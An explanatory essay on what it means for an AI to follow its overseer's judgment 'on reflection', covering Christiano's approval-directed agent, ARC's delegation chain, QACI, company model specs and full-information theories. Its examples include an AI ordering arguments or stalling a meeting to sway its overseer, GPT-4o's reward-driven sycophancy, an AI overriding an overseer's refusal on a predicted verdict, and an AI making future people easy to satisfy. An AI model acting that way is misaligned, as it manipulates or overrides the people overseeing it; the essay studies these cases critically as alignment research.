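# Defining the hypothetical reflection of an AI's overseer

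## What it means to follow an overseer's judgment on reflection

Anyone who builds an AI system that acts on its own has to decide whose judgment it should follow. The usual answer is a person or group, called its overseer. But the same person judges differently when rushed than when rested, and talking to someone who knows the subject changes their judgment too. One family of proposals therefore has the AI do what its overseer would approve of after thinking the matter over, or "on reflection", as philosophers tend to put it.

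The idea appeals to designers because nobody can write down a complete account of what is good, but a designer can describe a way of finding out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, is an ambitious form of it. More modest forms rely only on what one person would say about one action.

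Every version of this idea has to specify how long the overseer reflects, what they learn along the way, and from whom. A full description of these conditions is a reflection procedure, and the judgment the overseer reaches at the end (approve, reject or a rating) is the verdict. Two procedures can lead the same person to opposite verdicts on the same question. Until someone picks a procedure, "what the overseer would approve of on reflection" has no definite answer, and an AI told to follow it has to make up a procedure.

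### Christiano's approval-directed agent

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much-discussed version for a single overseer in December 2014. In his proposal, an AI called Arthur estimates the rating that a human called Hugh would give each possible action if he "considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. An AI that works this way is called an approval-directed agent.

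Christiano contrasted the approval-directed agent with the goal-directed agent that most writing on AI risk had assumed, which has an objective and looks for whatever actions achieve it. A goal-directed chess program plays the moves that win. Arthur, an approval-directed agent, plays the moves that his overseer Hugh would expect to win after thinking hard. If Hugh is a mediocre player, Arthur will pass over a brilliant sacrifice whose point Hugh cannot see. The weaker of the two limits how good Arthur's decisions can be. Christiano accepted this limitation because he expected the failures of approval-directed agents to be milder. If Hugh is bored and rates carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to pursue it against its makers and hide this from them.

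The rule uses Hugh's *expected* rating, so Arthur's choice can depend on how Hugh assigns ratings, as Christiano showed with the example of a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead rates a fatal crossing at, say, −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, and Arthur takes the detour. Hugh has the same knowledge and preferences in both cases. Only his way of assigning ratings has changed, which is easy to miss in the phrase "do what Hugh would approve of".

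In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano expressed the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the AI's human operator would consider *a* a good action "upon reflection". He acknowledged that V has no formal definition until someone defines "the operator" and "upon reflection", and he called defining reflection a tricky philosophical problem. He also explained why Hugh should judge actions rather than whole futures. To evaluate a future that might span billions of years, Hugh would need to learn more than humanity yet knows and become a radically different person, whereas to evaluate Arthur's next action, he needs to know what Arthur knows, and his reflection can stay fairly close to ordinary thinking.

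In one of the essay's examples, an AI considers taking its user's brain apart to build a better model of what the user wants. Christiano thinks the user obviously would not approve. But he allows that the user might decide, upon reflection, that the AI's confidence was justified and the case urgent enough. The AI should then go ahead, and he regards this as the intended behaviour. Whether this reassures anyone else will depend on what the reflection was like, starting with who supplied the evidence that the AI's confidence was justified.

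### Why the first reaction is not enough

Hugh's on-the-spot ratings can be a poor guide for Arthur because people approve of things in haste that they later regret, or because they lack some fact that would have stopped them, or because they feel flattered. Maximizing those ratings would still be simpler than following Hugh's judgment on reflection, since they are easy to collect and no one has to imagine what he would conclude after more thought.

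Training a model to earn immediate approval has already helped cause flattery in a deployed product. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with people far too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models keep to their developers' published rules, reports that OpenAI's rules already discouraged such behaviour. The company traced the change to improvements that included a new reward signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that ChatGPT users press. A thumbs-up takes about a second, so it measures immediate approval. The incident does not establish that slower ratings would have fixed the problem, since OpenAI did not run that comparison, but it makes the worry about immediate approval a practical one.

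Giving the overseer more time does not remove the worry either. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concedes that an AI seeking high ratings may come up with actions that distort a person's judgment when the person merely looks at them. One reader of the original proposal had imagined an extreme case in which a simulated Hugh sits in a box with a dial for his approval and receives a detailed description of every action Arthur could take. The reader argued that a wide enough search would include a description that brainwashes Hugh into turning the dial all the way up. If Hugh considers each action at length, he also spends longer with that description.

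So "at length" needs a definition, as another critic in the online debate argued against Christiano. The critic said that an approval-directed agent must learn, or its designers must specify, what "considered it at length" means, and that the agent also needs a model of the present human from which the reflection starts. The critic therefore doubted that the approach was much more robust than rival schemes that try to infer human values. A defender answered that Arthur need only imitate the ratings that Hugh gives after reflection, which it can learn from examples, and that a poor imitation would make Arthur less useful but not hostile.

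The defender may be right about the size of the damage. But Hugh gave each example rating after a certain amount of time with certain papers in front of him, and Arthur learns to imitate how Hugh rates under those conditions. When Arthur learns from examples, the data defines "at length" instead of the specification, and that makes the definition harder to inspect.

### The eight settings

It helps to write the missing part out. A verdict depends on the question, on the overseer as they are when the reflection begins, and on a number of choices about the reflection itself:

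verdict = V(*q*, *o*; *s*₁, …, *s*₈)

Here *q* is the question, *o* is the starting overseer, and *s*₁ to *s*₈ are the settings of the reflection procedure:

1. **Length:** how long the overseer thinks, and the stopping rule, which is the condition that ends the reflection and fixes the verdict.
2. **Information:** which facts the overseer has, from the papers on today's desk up to full information, meaning every fact that bears on the question.
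3. **Arguments and their order:** which arguments the overseer hears, and which of them come first.
4. **Advisers:** which people or AIs may inform the overseer or argue with them, without having a vote.
5. **Psychology:** which of the overseer's traits, such as impatience or loyalty, stay as they are and which may change.
6. **Number of deciders:** whether one person judges or several do, and, if several, which aggregation rule turns their verdicts into one.
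7. **Repeated runs:** what the AI does when two complete runs of the same procedure end in different verdicts.
8. **Running or predicting:** whether someone carries the reflection out, or the AI acts on a predicted verdict, its own estimate of how the reflection would end.

Some of these choices are idealizations, changes that make the imagined overseer better placed to judge than the real one. Examples are giving Hugh more facts and curing him of a prejudice. Other choices, such as the order of the arguments, need not make him better or worse placed to judge. They still have to be made, because Hugh has to hear the arguments in some order.

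In this notation, Arthur chooses the action whose verdict has the highest expected rating, given *o* and the eight settings. Arthur can gradually reduce its uncertainty about *o* by watching Hugh and asking him questions to learn what he cares about and how he reasons. Watching Hugh will not reveal whether "at length" means an hour or a year, because no fact about Hugh determines this. Two engineers could agree on every fact about Hugh, including how he would answer under any conditions, and still disagree about what he "would approve of on reflection" because they chose different settings.

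Even if Hugh chooses the settings for his own reflection, someone has to pick a starting point without the help of a reflection procedure. Letting him choose is sensible, because he surely has views on how he thinks best, and using those seems more respectful than imposing someone else's. But his opinion about how he ought to reflect is itself a judgment, and it may depend on the conditions under which he gives it. He might say one thing off the cuff and another after a week of reading about his own biases, and the designer would then have to say which one counts. It is better for whoever picks the starting point to know they are doing it.

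### The clinic example

A small made-up case makes the effect of a setting easy to follow. An AI asks its overseer for permission to close a village maternity clinic. Three arguments bear on the request, and each has a weight, positive if it favours closure and negative if it counts against:

- **P (+6):** births are safer in the city hospital.
- **Q (−3):** some women will not arrive in time.
- **R (−2):** the village was promised its clinic.

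The overseer keeps a running tally that starts at zero. An argument counts in full if it agrees with the current tally or if the tally is at zero when it arrives. An argument that goes against the current tally counts half, much as people discount arguments against a view they already hold. When the arguments run out, the overseer approves if the tally is above zero and rejects otherwise.

In the standard order the overseer hears R, then P, then Q:

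| Argument heard | Weight | What it adds | Tally afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | −2 | −2 (in full, since the tally is at zero) | −2 |
| P | +6 | +3 (half, since the tally is negative) | +1 |
| Q | −3 | −1.5 (half, since the tally is positive) | −0.5 |

The final tally is −0.5, so the overseer rejects the closure. An AI that wants the clinic closed would presumably present P first, and an overseer who signed immediately after hearing P would do so with the tally at +6. Immediate approval would then conflict with the verdict on reflection, even though nobody has lied to the overseer and the overseer's values have not changed.

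These numbers are only illustrative. No one surveyed a village or tested how far people discount unwelcome arguments, and different weights would give different results. The example also has one overseer, no adviser, a reflection that stops after the third argument, and a psychology that includes the habit of halving, and each of these settings could be different.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

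Christiano's agent was a thought experiment, but AI companies now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In writing them, the companies have to deal with the same gap between what people ask for and what those people would want after some thought.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document about its model Claude, lists five things for Claude to attend to when helping someone: the person's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards they would expect an answer to meet, their autonomy, and their wellbeing, which includes long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests. Final goals come closest to what a person would endorse on reflection. In the document's example, someone who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out the other bugs it notices.

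However, a person already has a final goal before they reach a verdict, and the goal may not determine the verdict. Suppose the clinic's overseer has safe births as a final goal. Arguments P and Q both appeal to that goal but support opposite decisions, while argument R is about a promise and has nothing to do with safety. Claude could know the overseer's final goal perfectly and still not know whether they would close the clinic.

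When Claude and a person disagree, Askell and colleagues mostly side with the person's actual decision. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should attempt the fix as asked. This respect for autonomy covers decisions "within their own life and purview", which may well exclude decisions about a village's clinic. Askell and colleagues also want Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. That seems to rule out ignoring an order to stop because Claude believes the humans would withdraw it on reflection.

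OpenAI is more explicit. On 29 October 2026, it rewrote its public rulebook, the Model Spec, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models will meet situations their instructions do not address, and will need to understand what people intend and value.

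*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage that bears on reflection. OpenAI does not want a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", or one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants and so substitutes its own judgment for theirs. GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model in the document, should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, a user might on reflection regret sending an angry email, and GPT can raise that and help them think it through. But GPT may not act as if the user had already made up their mind merely because it can guess what they will conclude.

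GPT and Arthur act differently when the overseer's present instruction conflicts with what the AI predicts the overseer would decide on reflection. If the clinic's overseer hurriedly orders the closure, and the AI correctly predicts that the standard run would reject it, Arthur keeps the clinic open. GPT, if it follows the Spec, tells the overseer about the women who will not arrive in time and about the promise, and then waits for an answer. If the overseer has instead refused the closure, and the AI predicts that a longer reflection would end in approval, Arthur closes the clinic over the overseer's stated objection, while GPT may only argue for closing it. Arthur's makers could avoid this result by having Hugh rate unauthorized closures very low, but then Arthur's decision would depend on Hugh's respect for present refusals, when it was supposed to depend on the prediction.

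OpenAI has thus come close to fixing one of the eight settings, the choice between running and predicting. It handles multiple deciders by ranking them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes a chain of command that includes the Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company defended this by arguing that training a model to choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, would make OpenAI the judge of morality on a very broad scale. According to Mowshowitz, the October update left the chain fundamentally unchanged. The chain determines whose instruction prevails, not how several overseers would reach a joint verdict on a clinic.

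The passage also makes GPT an adviser, since GPT raises considerations that the user has missed. OpenAI does not say there which consideration should come first, which of the user's traits should count as part of them and which as a passing mood, or how GPT should treat a user whose decision would change from one day to the next. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The angry email fits this complaint because almost any procedure would conclude that the user would regret it, so the example cannot help anyone choose between procedures. Constantin notes that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so GPT may not fully follow the rule about predicted decisions.

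The passage's only guidance on how long the overseer should reflect is the phrase "think more deliberately". Ten minutes would probably be enough for the email, but nobody would want to settle the clinic question that quickly. Christiano suggested a few hours when he needed a figure for "at length".

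## How long the reflection lasts and what ends it

Christiano chose a few hours because he worried about how a longer reflection would affect the person reflecting. In the 2014 proposal he warned that asking what he would say after thinking for a very long time "might have a surprising answer". Someone who thinks for years, or notices that they are a character in a thought experiment, may come to care less about the real world or become convinced that they live in a simulation. Arthur would learn little about what Hugh wants for the village from such a person's verdict on a village clinic.

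### A few hours at a desk

Christiano expected Hugh's values and beliefs to change little over a few hours of thought. He also thought a short reflection would be easier for Arthur to predict than a long one and less likely to lead to unanticipated lines of thought. He suspected that a designer could narrow the condition further, to a few hours of sitting at a desk "under completely normal conditions". This would rule out a reflection in which Hugh sits alone in a blank room, wondering whether he is real. Christiano thought the problem was much worse for his 2012 proposal, a formal definition that relied on an extremely long imagined reflection.

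But a change in priorities is not always damage. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's Constitution, likes to imagine a ghost of himself that has left his body and can look at the whole world. The ghost starts with his present values, including his wish for status. Carlsmith expects it to lose interest in him fairly soon, because it can see that he is one creature among a great many. He seems comfortable with this, but one of his readers was not and asked why anyone should imagine their ideal self that way.

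Limiting the reflection to a few hours prevents most changes of either kind, so the designer does not have to decide who is right. But it also prevents changes that Hugh would have been glad of.

### Questions that take longer

People get some questions wrong only because they have no time to think. A researcher debating with Christiano how to infer values from behaviour gave the example of a patient choosing between a conventional pill and a homeopathic one. The patient starts out 90% confident that homeopathy works better, then sees a controlled trial that favours conventional medicine. With no time to think, the patient fails to connect the trial with the choice and takes the homeopathic pill. With time, but with the same evidence and the same wish to get well, the patient makes the connection and takes the conventional one.

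An afternoon of reflection would be plenty for the question about the pill, but not for deciding whether some alien form of life matters morally, which may require concepts that nobody has yet. Ordinary practice also suggests that more time helps. Someone who is cold and tired rests before tackling a hard problem, and someone with money to spare might fly in experts and hold a conference. Both expect to reach a better conclusion this way.

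Christiano accepts this for some purposes. When he discussed how to define what is good in general, he said he would let deliberation continue long enough "that we expect it to have converged adequately". The advantage is that the designer needs no theory of how the person's mind works and only has to predict what will happen as they reflect.

The two positions are compatible, because Hugh's few hours are for rating Arthur's next action, and convergence is for defining the good. But some single actions raise questions that need the longer reflection. Closing a clinic may be such an action, and building a more powerful AI surely is. Arthur would need some way to tell when a few hours aren't enough.

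### Four stopping rules

Nobody can apply "converged adequately" without saying how to recognize convergence. There are several ways to decide that a reflection is over, and each can go wrong.

The simplest way to end the reflection is to set a fixed time limit. Suppose the clinic's overseer spends an hour on each argument, and the tally is −2 after one hour, +1 after two and −0.5 after three. A two-hour limit then ends in approval and a three-hour limit in rejection, although the overseer and the case file are the same. Whoever sets the limit can therefore determine the verdict without changing the evidence. An AI that controls the pace of the meeting can do the same under a limit someone else has set, by dwelling on the safety of the city hospital until time runs out. A fixed limit does have the advantage that nobody can dispute when it has been reached. But a limit that suits a decision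 about an angry email is far too short for one about a clinic, so the designer needs several limits and a way to decide which one applies to each question.

A designer could instead wait until the verdict stops changing. This works quite well in the standard run, because the verdict flips with each argument after R and the overseer has to keep going until the arguments run out. But a verdict can also stay the same for bad reasons. If the overseer takes an hour for lunch after hearing P, the tally stays at +1, and a rule that requires one unchanged hour approves the closure. Fatigue has the same effect, because a tired person stops thinking of new considerations and their verdict stops changing.

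Dogma is harder to spot. Suppose the overseer gives unwelcome arguments no weight, instead of half. R takes the tally to −2, P adds nothing, and Q takes it to −5. The verdict is "reject" throughout, so it is completely stable, but the point about safer births had no effect on it. Carlsmith observes that some people might even endorse reflecting like this, using a procedure that would lock in certain beliefs early and leave them permanently ignorant.

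To rule out fatigue, the designer can let the overseer sleep and then ask again. To check for dogmatism, someone can present the best opposing argument and ask the overseer to explain it in terms its supporters would accept. An overseer who can do this without changing their verdict is more likely to have settled, though a clever dogmatist might also pass. The closeness of the verdict matters too. One moderate objection is enough to reverse a verdict of +1, while reversing a +20 would take far more, but a rule that looks only at "approve" or "reject" treats the two alike.

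Another option is to let the overseer say when the matter is settled. An advantage is that the overseer knows whether they still have doubts, which an observer may not. But an overseer in a hurry can declare the clinic settled at +1 too soon. Some scrupulous people would never declare anything settled, so Arthur would need a default for reflections that never end.

In his work on ideal selves, Carlsmith notes that if someone brainwashed him into wanting only paperclips, he would probably look back on the experience as seeing the light. A person whose reflection has gone badly wrong may therefore say they are finished as sincerely as someone whose reflection has gone well.

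The last rule weighs further thought against its cost. Let *p* be the chance that another hour would correct a mistaken verdict, *L* the loss from acting on the mistake, and *c* the cost of the hour. The overseer continues as long as

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose there is a 10% chance that another hour of reflection would correct a mistake, and the mistake would mean a loss of 100. The hour is worth taking if the loss from spending it is less than 10. This rule sensibly gives more time to weightier questions, which a single time limit cannot do. But the overseer has to estimate *p*, the chance that they have missed something, before they know what they have missed. After two arguments, the clinic's overseer has not thought about the women who will not arrive in time. If they feel sure of themselves, they will put *p* near zero and stop, so dogmatism can still end the reflection too early.

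The cost *c* is also hard to define when nobody carries out the reflection. If Hugh actually reflects for an hour, he loses that hour. If Arthur only predicts what Hugh would conclude, Hugh loses nothing, and under the rule the imagined Hugh may never stop. The designer then has to count something else as the cost, such as Arthur's computing time or the harm done while the question is unanswered. In the clinic case, waiting might harm women who would have been safer in the city.

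### Handing over to tomorrow's self

A designer who wants the safety of short reflection and the reach of long reflection can try to build a long one out of short pieces. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organization that Christiano founded, sketched such a design in 2021 in an appendix to its report on "eliciting latent knowledge". This is the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, including things that its human supervisors cannot see for themselves. ARC asked what people could do with an AI if they had solved that problem, so that they could ask about any possible future and get true answers to questions they understood. Its suggestion was a chain of delegation:

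1. The AI considers many actions it could take now. Each leads to a different tomorrow, with a slightly different version of the person in it. In one of them the AI has locked the door overnight, and in another it has not.
2. The person asks the AI about these future selves, for instance whether they are safe, and whether they are really the same person or an impostor who looks right on camera. The person then picks the self whose decisions they would most trust. If one self has had dinner and the other has missed a meal, that counts in favour of the first.
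3. The chosen self picks a successor in the same way. Since this self does not exist yet, the AI predicts whom they would pick.
4. The process repeats for a long time. The AI then chooses its action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

No one in the chain has to evaluate the distant future until they are ready. Today's person makes a judgment about roughly the next 24 hours, which is within their competence, and leaves the hard questions to people who have had time to prepare for them. They will usually choose their own future self as successor, but they may choose someone else if they are about to die or think another person is wiser.

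ARC did not expect the AI to predict in any detail what the thousandth delegate will think. The AI mainly has to keep people safe, acquire resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want. ARC was explicit that this assumes a lot, including that the people involved are basically reasonable and that keeping them safe does not put the AI at a serious disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals.

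An AI that followed the chain would probably keep the clinic open while the overseer was thinking, since it is easier to close a clinic later than to reopen one after the midwives have left. But the chain has no rule for when the overseer is done. ARC says to run the process "for a long time", which implies a fixed duration but doesn't give its length.

The idea is still under consideration at ARC, though undeveloped. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher giving his personal view, prefers a local version to what he calls the science-fiction picture of a committee of the thousand greatest minds. In the local version, the AI helps the user stay safe and learn about the world according to the user's current preferences, and defers to the user's future self on hard questions. Winer thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align an AI to, and he expects that nobody will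 be able to test such techniques for years.

### The same day, over and over

Tamsin Leake, in *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, gets a long reflection out of a single day. The acronym stands for question-answer counterfactual interval, and the dialogue uses characters from a Japanese animated series to explain it. The plan goes as follows:

1. Before the AI begins its work, a program on the user's computer generates a very large random file, called the question.
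2. The user, who knows the whole plan, spends a day on it and then writes a file in reply, called the answer.
3. Only now does the AI start. Its goal refers back to the day that has just passed, and depends on what the user would have answered if the question file had contained some other text.
4. The designer fixes the opening text in advance. It might be a request for an action that saves the world. The imagined user thinks about this for a day and writes down whatever progress they have made.
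5. Those notes become the question in another imagined version of the same day, and the user's reply to them becomes the question in the next.
6. The loop ends when an answer starts with a set phrase, "okay, i'm done for sure:". The user follows it with a mathematical formula that gives every action a score, and the AI looks for the action that scores highest.

The random file is so long that the same string is very unlikely to appear elsewhere, so the designers can use it to refer to that particular day in mathematical terms. They schedule that day to end before the AI launches because an AI that could talk to the user during it might manipulate them into giving an easy answer.

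One of Leake's characters objects that people's values should be free to develop, but this plan freezes them on one particular day. Another replies that a reasonable person's views about how values should change are worth freezing. If asked what they want, such a person would ask for everyone to be able to reflect and choose for themselves, not for everyone to watch the most popular television programme of 2023. This seems right about reasonable people, so the plan depends heavily on picking a reasonable person.

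Under this plan, the reflection ends when the overseer declares the matter settled, so the plan shares that rule's weaknesses. Critics also pointed out that rare accidents become likely over millions of imagined days. The user might be hit by a lorry on a walk, or spill coffee on the keyboard and type gibberish that the AI takes for the final formula. The plan's author suggested putting slightly different versions of each question to a thousand copies of the user and discarding garbled replies. That would deal with accidents like the spilled coffee, but it would help less if someone else's AI broke into the user's computer and wrote the answer.

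ARC's delegates live through their days and grow older, while Leake's user starts every day in the same state and knows about the other days only from the file. This removes fatigue as a reason for the reflection to stall, but everything the user learns has to pass through the notes. There is plenty of room for them, since a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, but it is less clear whether a person can pick up a hard problem from notes alone.

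*Solving math problems by relay* gives some idea of the difficulty. In this small experiment, people worked on math problems in short turns and passed their notes to the next person. One participant said it felt much like returning to their own problem after a break. If the notes left out what had been tried or, crucially, what to do next, the participant had to work it out again. The groups did not find the problems easy, but this may have been because of the problems, the teams or the software, so the result is weak evidence about relays in general. Leake's user at least writes for a reader who thinks exactly as they do. But time spent catching up each morning still leaves less of the day for new work, and once the notes take a whole day to absorb, progress stops.

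### How small steps add up

Small steps are easier to judge than large ones, but many of them can still lead a long way. Suppose each daily handover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that nobody later corrects. After ten years, or 3,650 handovers, the chance of having avoided any such error is 0.999 to the power 3,650, which is less than 3%. The rate is invented, but any fixed rate above zero has the same effect given enough days. Drift can also happen without a mistake, since a person might accept every successor as almost identical to the one before and still be horrified by the thousandth.

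ARC acknowledged that small errors could lead the chain to bad conclusions. It called the risk reasonable and essentially unavoidable, because everyone already makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow, and trusts their future selves to carry on sensibly. ARC argued that if people cannot reach good conclusions this way, they have little hope even without AI.

A sceptic might be wary of relying too heavily on the comparison with an ordinary life, since ordinary lives last only decades and most people have friends who notice when they start to change. The comparison does show that the chain adds no new kind of error, but the amount of error may still change when an AI helps choose each successor, or when the chain runs for far longer than a life.

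The daily check catches crude problems, since a person can see whether tomorrow's self has eaten or been shot. They may not notice that tomorrow's self has spent an hour with a skilled manipulator. ARC's tentative remedy is to compare many possible copies of the person and distrust an odd one out. Harm can also happen without a manipulator. ARC imagined people breathing air slightly different from what they are used to. They feel fine, but over the years their judgment goes astray, so slowly that no single day looks worse than the one before. ARC advised keeping people, where possible, in the conditions to which they are adapted, which is close to extending Christiano's desk over a lifetime.

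The AI itself is another source of drift. It may find it easier to make future people pleased with their situation than to make the situation good. ARC proposed that the people who assess a possible future should not be the ones living in it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the people in that future easy to satisfy.

QACI limits drift more simply, by starting every day with the original person, so a change of outlook can only be passed on through the notes. But the notes can also pass on a bad idea, and because the same person reads them each day, an argument that wrongly convinces the user on one day will probably do so on the next. QACI's author has admitted to having no answer to ideas that spread through the copies this way, beyond thinking it unlikely.

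A designer could add a safeguard to either scheme by periodically showing the results to the starting overseer and letting them veto the results. This would keep the reflection from reaching conclusions the overseer would find appalling, but it would also defeat the purpose of a long reflection, which is to get beyond what the starting overseer can understand.

### Is any limit long enough?

Carlsmith objects to setting any limit on the reflection. Suppose someone tells him that what is valuable for him is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies spending a thousand years checking every step. He would ask why it isn't a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Whatever the limit, a more thorough procedure might find a mistake that this one missed. He compares choosing a limit to a game of naming the largest number,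 and pictures an army of copies of himself that can never set off because there is always another supervisor to wait for.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the clinic example. Suppose the overseer rejects the closure at −0.5, then thinks for another hour and finds a further argument in favour, with a weight of +2. Because this argument goes against the current tally, it adds only +1, but that brings the total to +0.5 and the overseer approves the closure. The overseer can never be certain that another hour would make no difference.

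Every sufficiently long reflection might reach the same conclusions, in which case the exact limit would not matter. Carlsmith grants that this would be convenient, but notes that someone would still have to choose which kind of reflection to prolong, unless a wide range of kinds led to the same conclusions.

The objection is strongest against the claim that the outcome of the reflection is what makes something valuable, because an arbitrary limit would then make value itself arbitrary. Carlsmith says he is not asking which procedure people could feasibly run, or which one they would be happy to trust over their present selves, but an AI's designer usually is. Christiano takes this practical view in his reply to Carlsmith. He agrees that "what an idealized version of me would judge good" does not work well as a definition, but finds it a useful guide for people who are too busy preventing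 disaster to think properly. They can take small steps, each approved by the previous self, and trust their improved selves to judge later steps better than they could. He expects this to fix the most obvious problems but not to settle the hard questions about which improvements are best.

By that standard, a procedure only has to be better than the available alternatives. Three hours of reflection on the clinic are better than signing after hearing P, even if a fourth hour might reverse the result. Carlsmith similarly concedes that his possible selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote the world's resources to eating bricks, so he can defer to them on that point.

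The reply helps less when two procedures are both good enough but give opposite verdicts, as the two-hour and three-hour reflections do. The consequences of a wrong verdict then matter. If the overseer rejects the proposal to close the village's clinic, the clinic can still be closed a month later, so an AI can treat "reject" as provisional and let the overseer keep thinking. If the clinic closes and its staff find other jobs, it will be too late for the overseer to reconsider.

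## What the overseer knows, and whether full information is possible

An overseer can think about the clinic for a year without discovering that the regional health authority plans to build an ambulance base just outside the village. Extra time helps people connect facts they already have, as it helped the patient with the homeopathic pill, but the designer still has to decide which facts the overseer starts with.

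The ambulance base, S, gets a weight of +2 because it shortens the journey for women in labour. If the overseer hears S last in the standard order, it moves the tally from −0.5 to +0.5, and they approve the closure. The overseer is the same person with the same habits, and the only new information is a line from a planning document.

### Four levels of information

At a minimum, the imagined overseer knows what the real one knows today. The designer can add whatever the AI knows, or every fact that bears on the question, including facts nobody has discovered. At the highest level of information, the overseer also has first-hand experience of each outcome. For example, they know what it is like to give birth in the city hospital and in an ambulance on the way there.

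| What the overseer has | In the clinic example | Final tally | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they know today | R, P and Q | −0.5 | Reject |
| What the AI knows | Also S, if the AI has read the authority's plans | +0.5 | Approve |
| Every relevant fact | Also S, and anything nobody has found yet | +0.5, if S is the only missing fact | Approve |
| Every fact, plus first-hand experience | Also the ambulance ride, which might double the weight of Q | −1 | Reject |

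In the last row, Q has a weight of −6. The tally rises from −2 to +1 as before, then falls, and S brings it back only to −1. The doubling is invented, but someone who had been through such a journey would plausibly give it more weight than someone who had read about it.

An AI that follows the first row has to act as if it knew no more than its overseer. It keeps the clinic open because of a long journey, even though it knows the journey will soon be shorter. In the third row the overseer is never ignorant, but nobody can work out the tally because nobody has a list of the undiscovered facts.

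### Which facts are relevant

Giving the overseer "every fact that bears on the question" still requires someone to decide which facts bear on it. An obvious test is that a fact is relevant if learning it would change the verdict. Suppose the overseer has rejected the closure at −0.5, and two facts in its favour remain, each of which would add 0.3 to the tally. Either one alone would leave the tally at −0.2 and the verdict unchanged, so the test discards both. Together they would have brought the tally to +0.1 and reversed the verdict. Testing the facts in combination would fix this, but a hundred facts can be combined in more than 10³⁰ ways.

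The test also admits too many facts. If the overseer learns that the village midwife once jilted their brother, they may well close the clinic. That fact changes the verdict, but most people would say it has nothing to do with maternity care. A designer could admit only facts that *ought* to change the verdict, but would then be making a judgment about clinics, which was supposed to be the overseer's job.

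*Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), by the philosopher David Sobel, offers a better filter. A desire is a desire for something, and the purpose of information is to give the person an accurate idea of what that thing would really be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to eat it may still love it. Sobel was replying to another philosopher, David Enoch, who argued that anyone who thinks a person's desires make things good for them has no reason to prefer informed desires to the ones the person has now. Enoch compared this to putting fresh batteries in a watch, which people do because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it three o'clock, there would be no reason to improve the watch.

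By this standard the ambulance base is relevant and the jilted brother is not, which seems right. It is less clear whether R, the promise to the village, is relevant, because knowing about a promise does not tell anyone what life without the clinic will be like. Sobel was writing about what is good for a single person, where it makes sense to focus on what things would be like for them. An overseer who decides for other people also has obligations, and will need a broader standard.

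### How philosophers arrived at full information

The theories behind the upper levels began as attempts to say what is good for a person without assuming a list of good things. The simplest proposal, that whatever someone wants is good for them, fails for anyone who wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the revisions that followed. The person should know the drug's effects, and probably the alternatives too. They need the capacity to understand all this, and they need experience, because a description of a film does not tell a viewer what effect the film will have on them. Each requirement seems modest, but together they require the person to have lived every life open to them.

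Richard Brandt's 1979 version is more practical. He considered a desire rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. For example, if someone craves a third drink every evening but loses the craving after picturing the next morning's headache each time, the craving was irrational. Brandt allowed only available information and excluded the influence of rewards, punishments, artificially induced feelings and an adviser's prestige.

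The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, in the first volume of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that Brandt's procedure confuses conditioning with deliberation. Repetition can extinguish a desire without giving the person any reason to abandon it, so the procedure may separate healthy desires from unhealthy ones without identifying the rational ones. To keep his account tied to reality, Brandt counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition would *actually* diminish it. The chapter replies that "would" still refers to something that has not happened. An AI predicting how a hundred repetitions would affect its overseer faces the same difficulty, because it has no such repetitions to observe.

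Most later critics attack Peter Railton's version. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but does not know it, and milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, history and surroundings and makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. He then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. Lonnie-Plus would want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie even though Lonnie finds them distasteful.

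Railton asks for Lonnie-Plus's advice rather than his own wishes, because Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus need different things. An essay by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. They should look up the session times, but their fully informed self has no wish to, because they already know them. Hugh's ratings of Arthur's actions are closer to advice than to wishes, so Christiano's proposal avoids this problem as long as Hugh keeps Arthur's position in mind.

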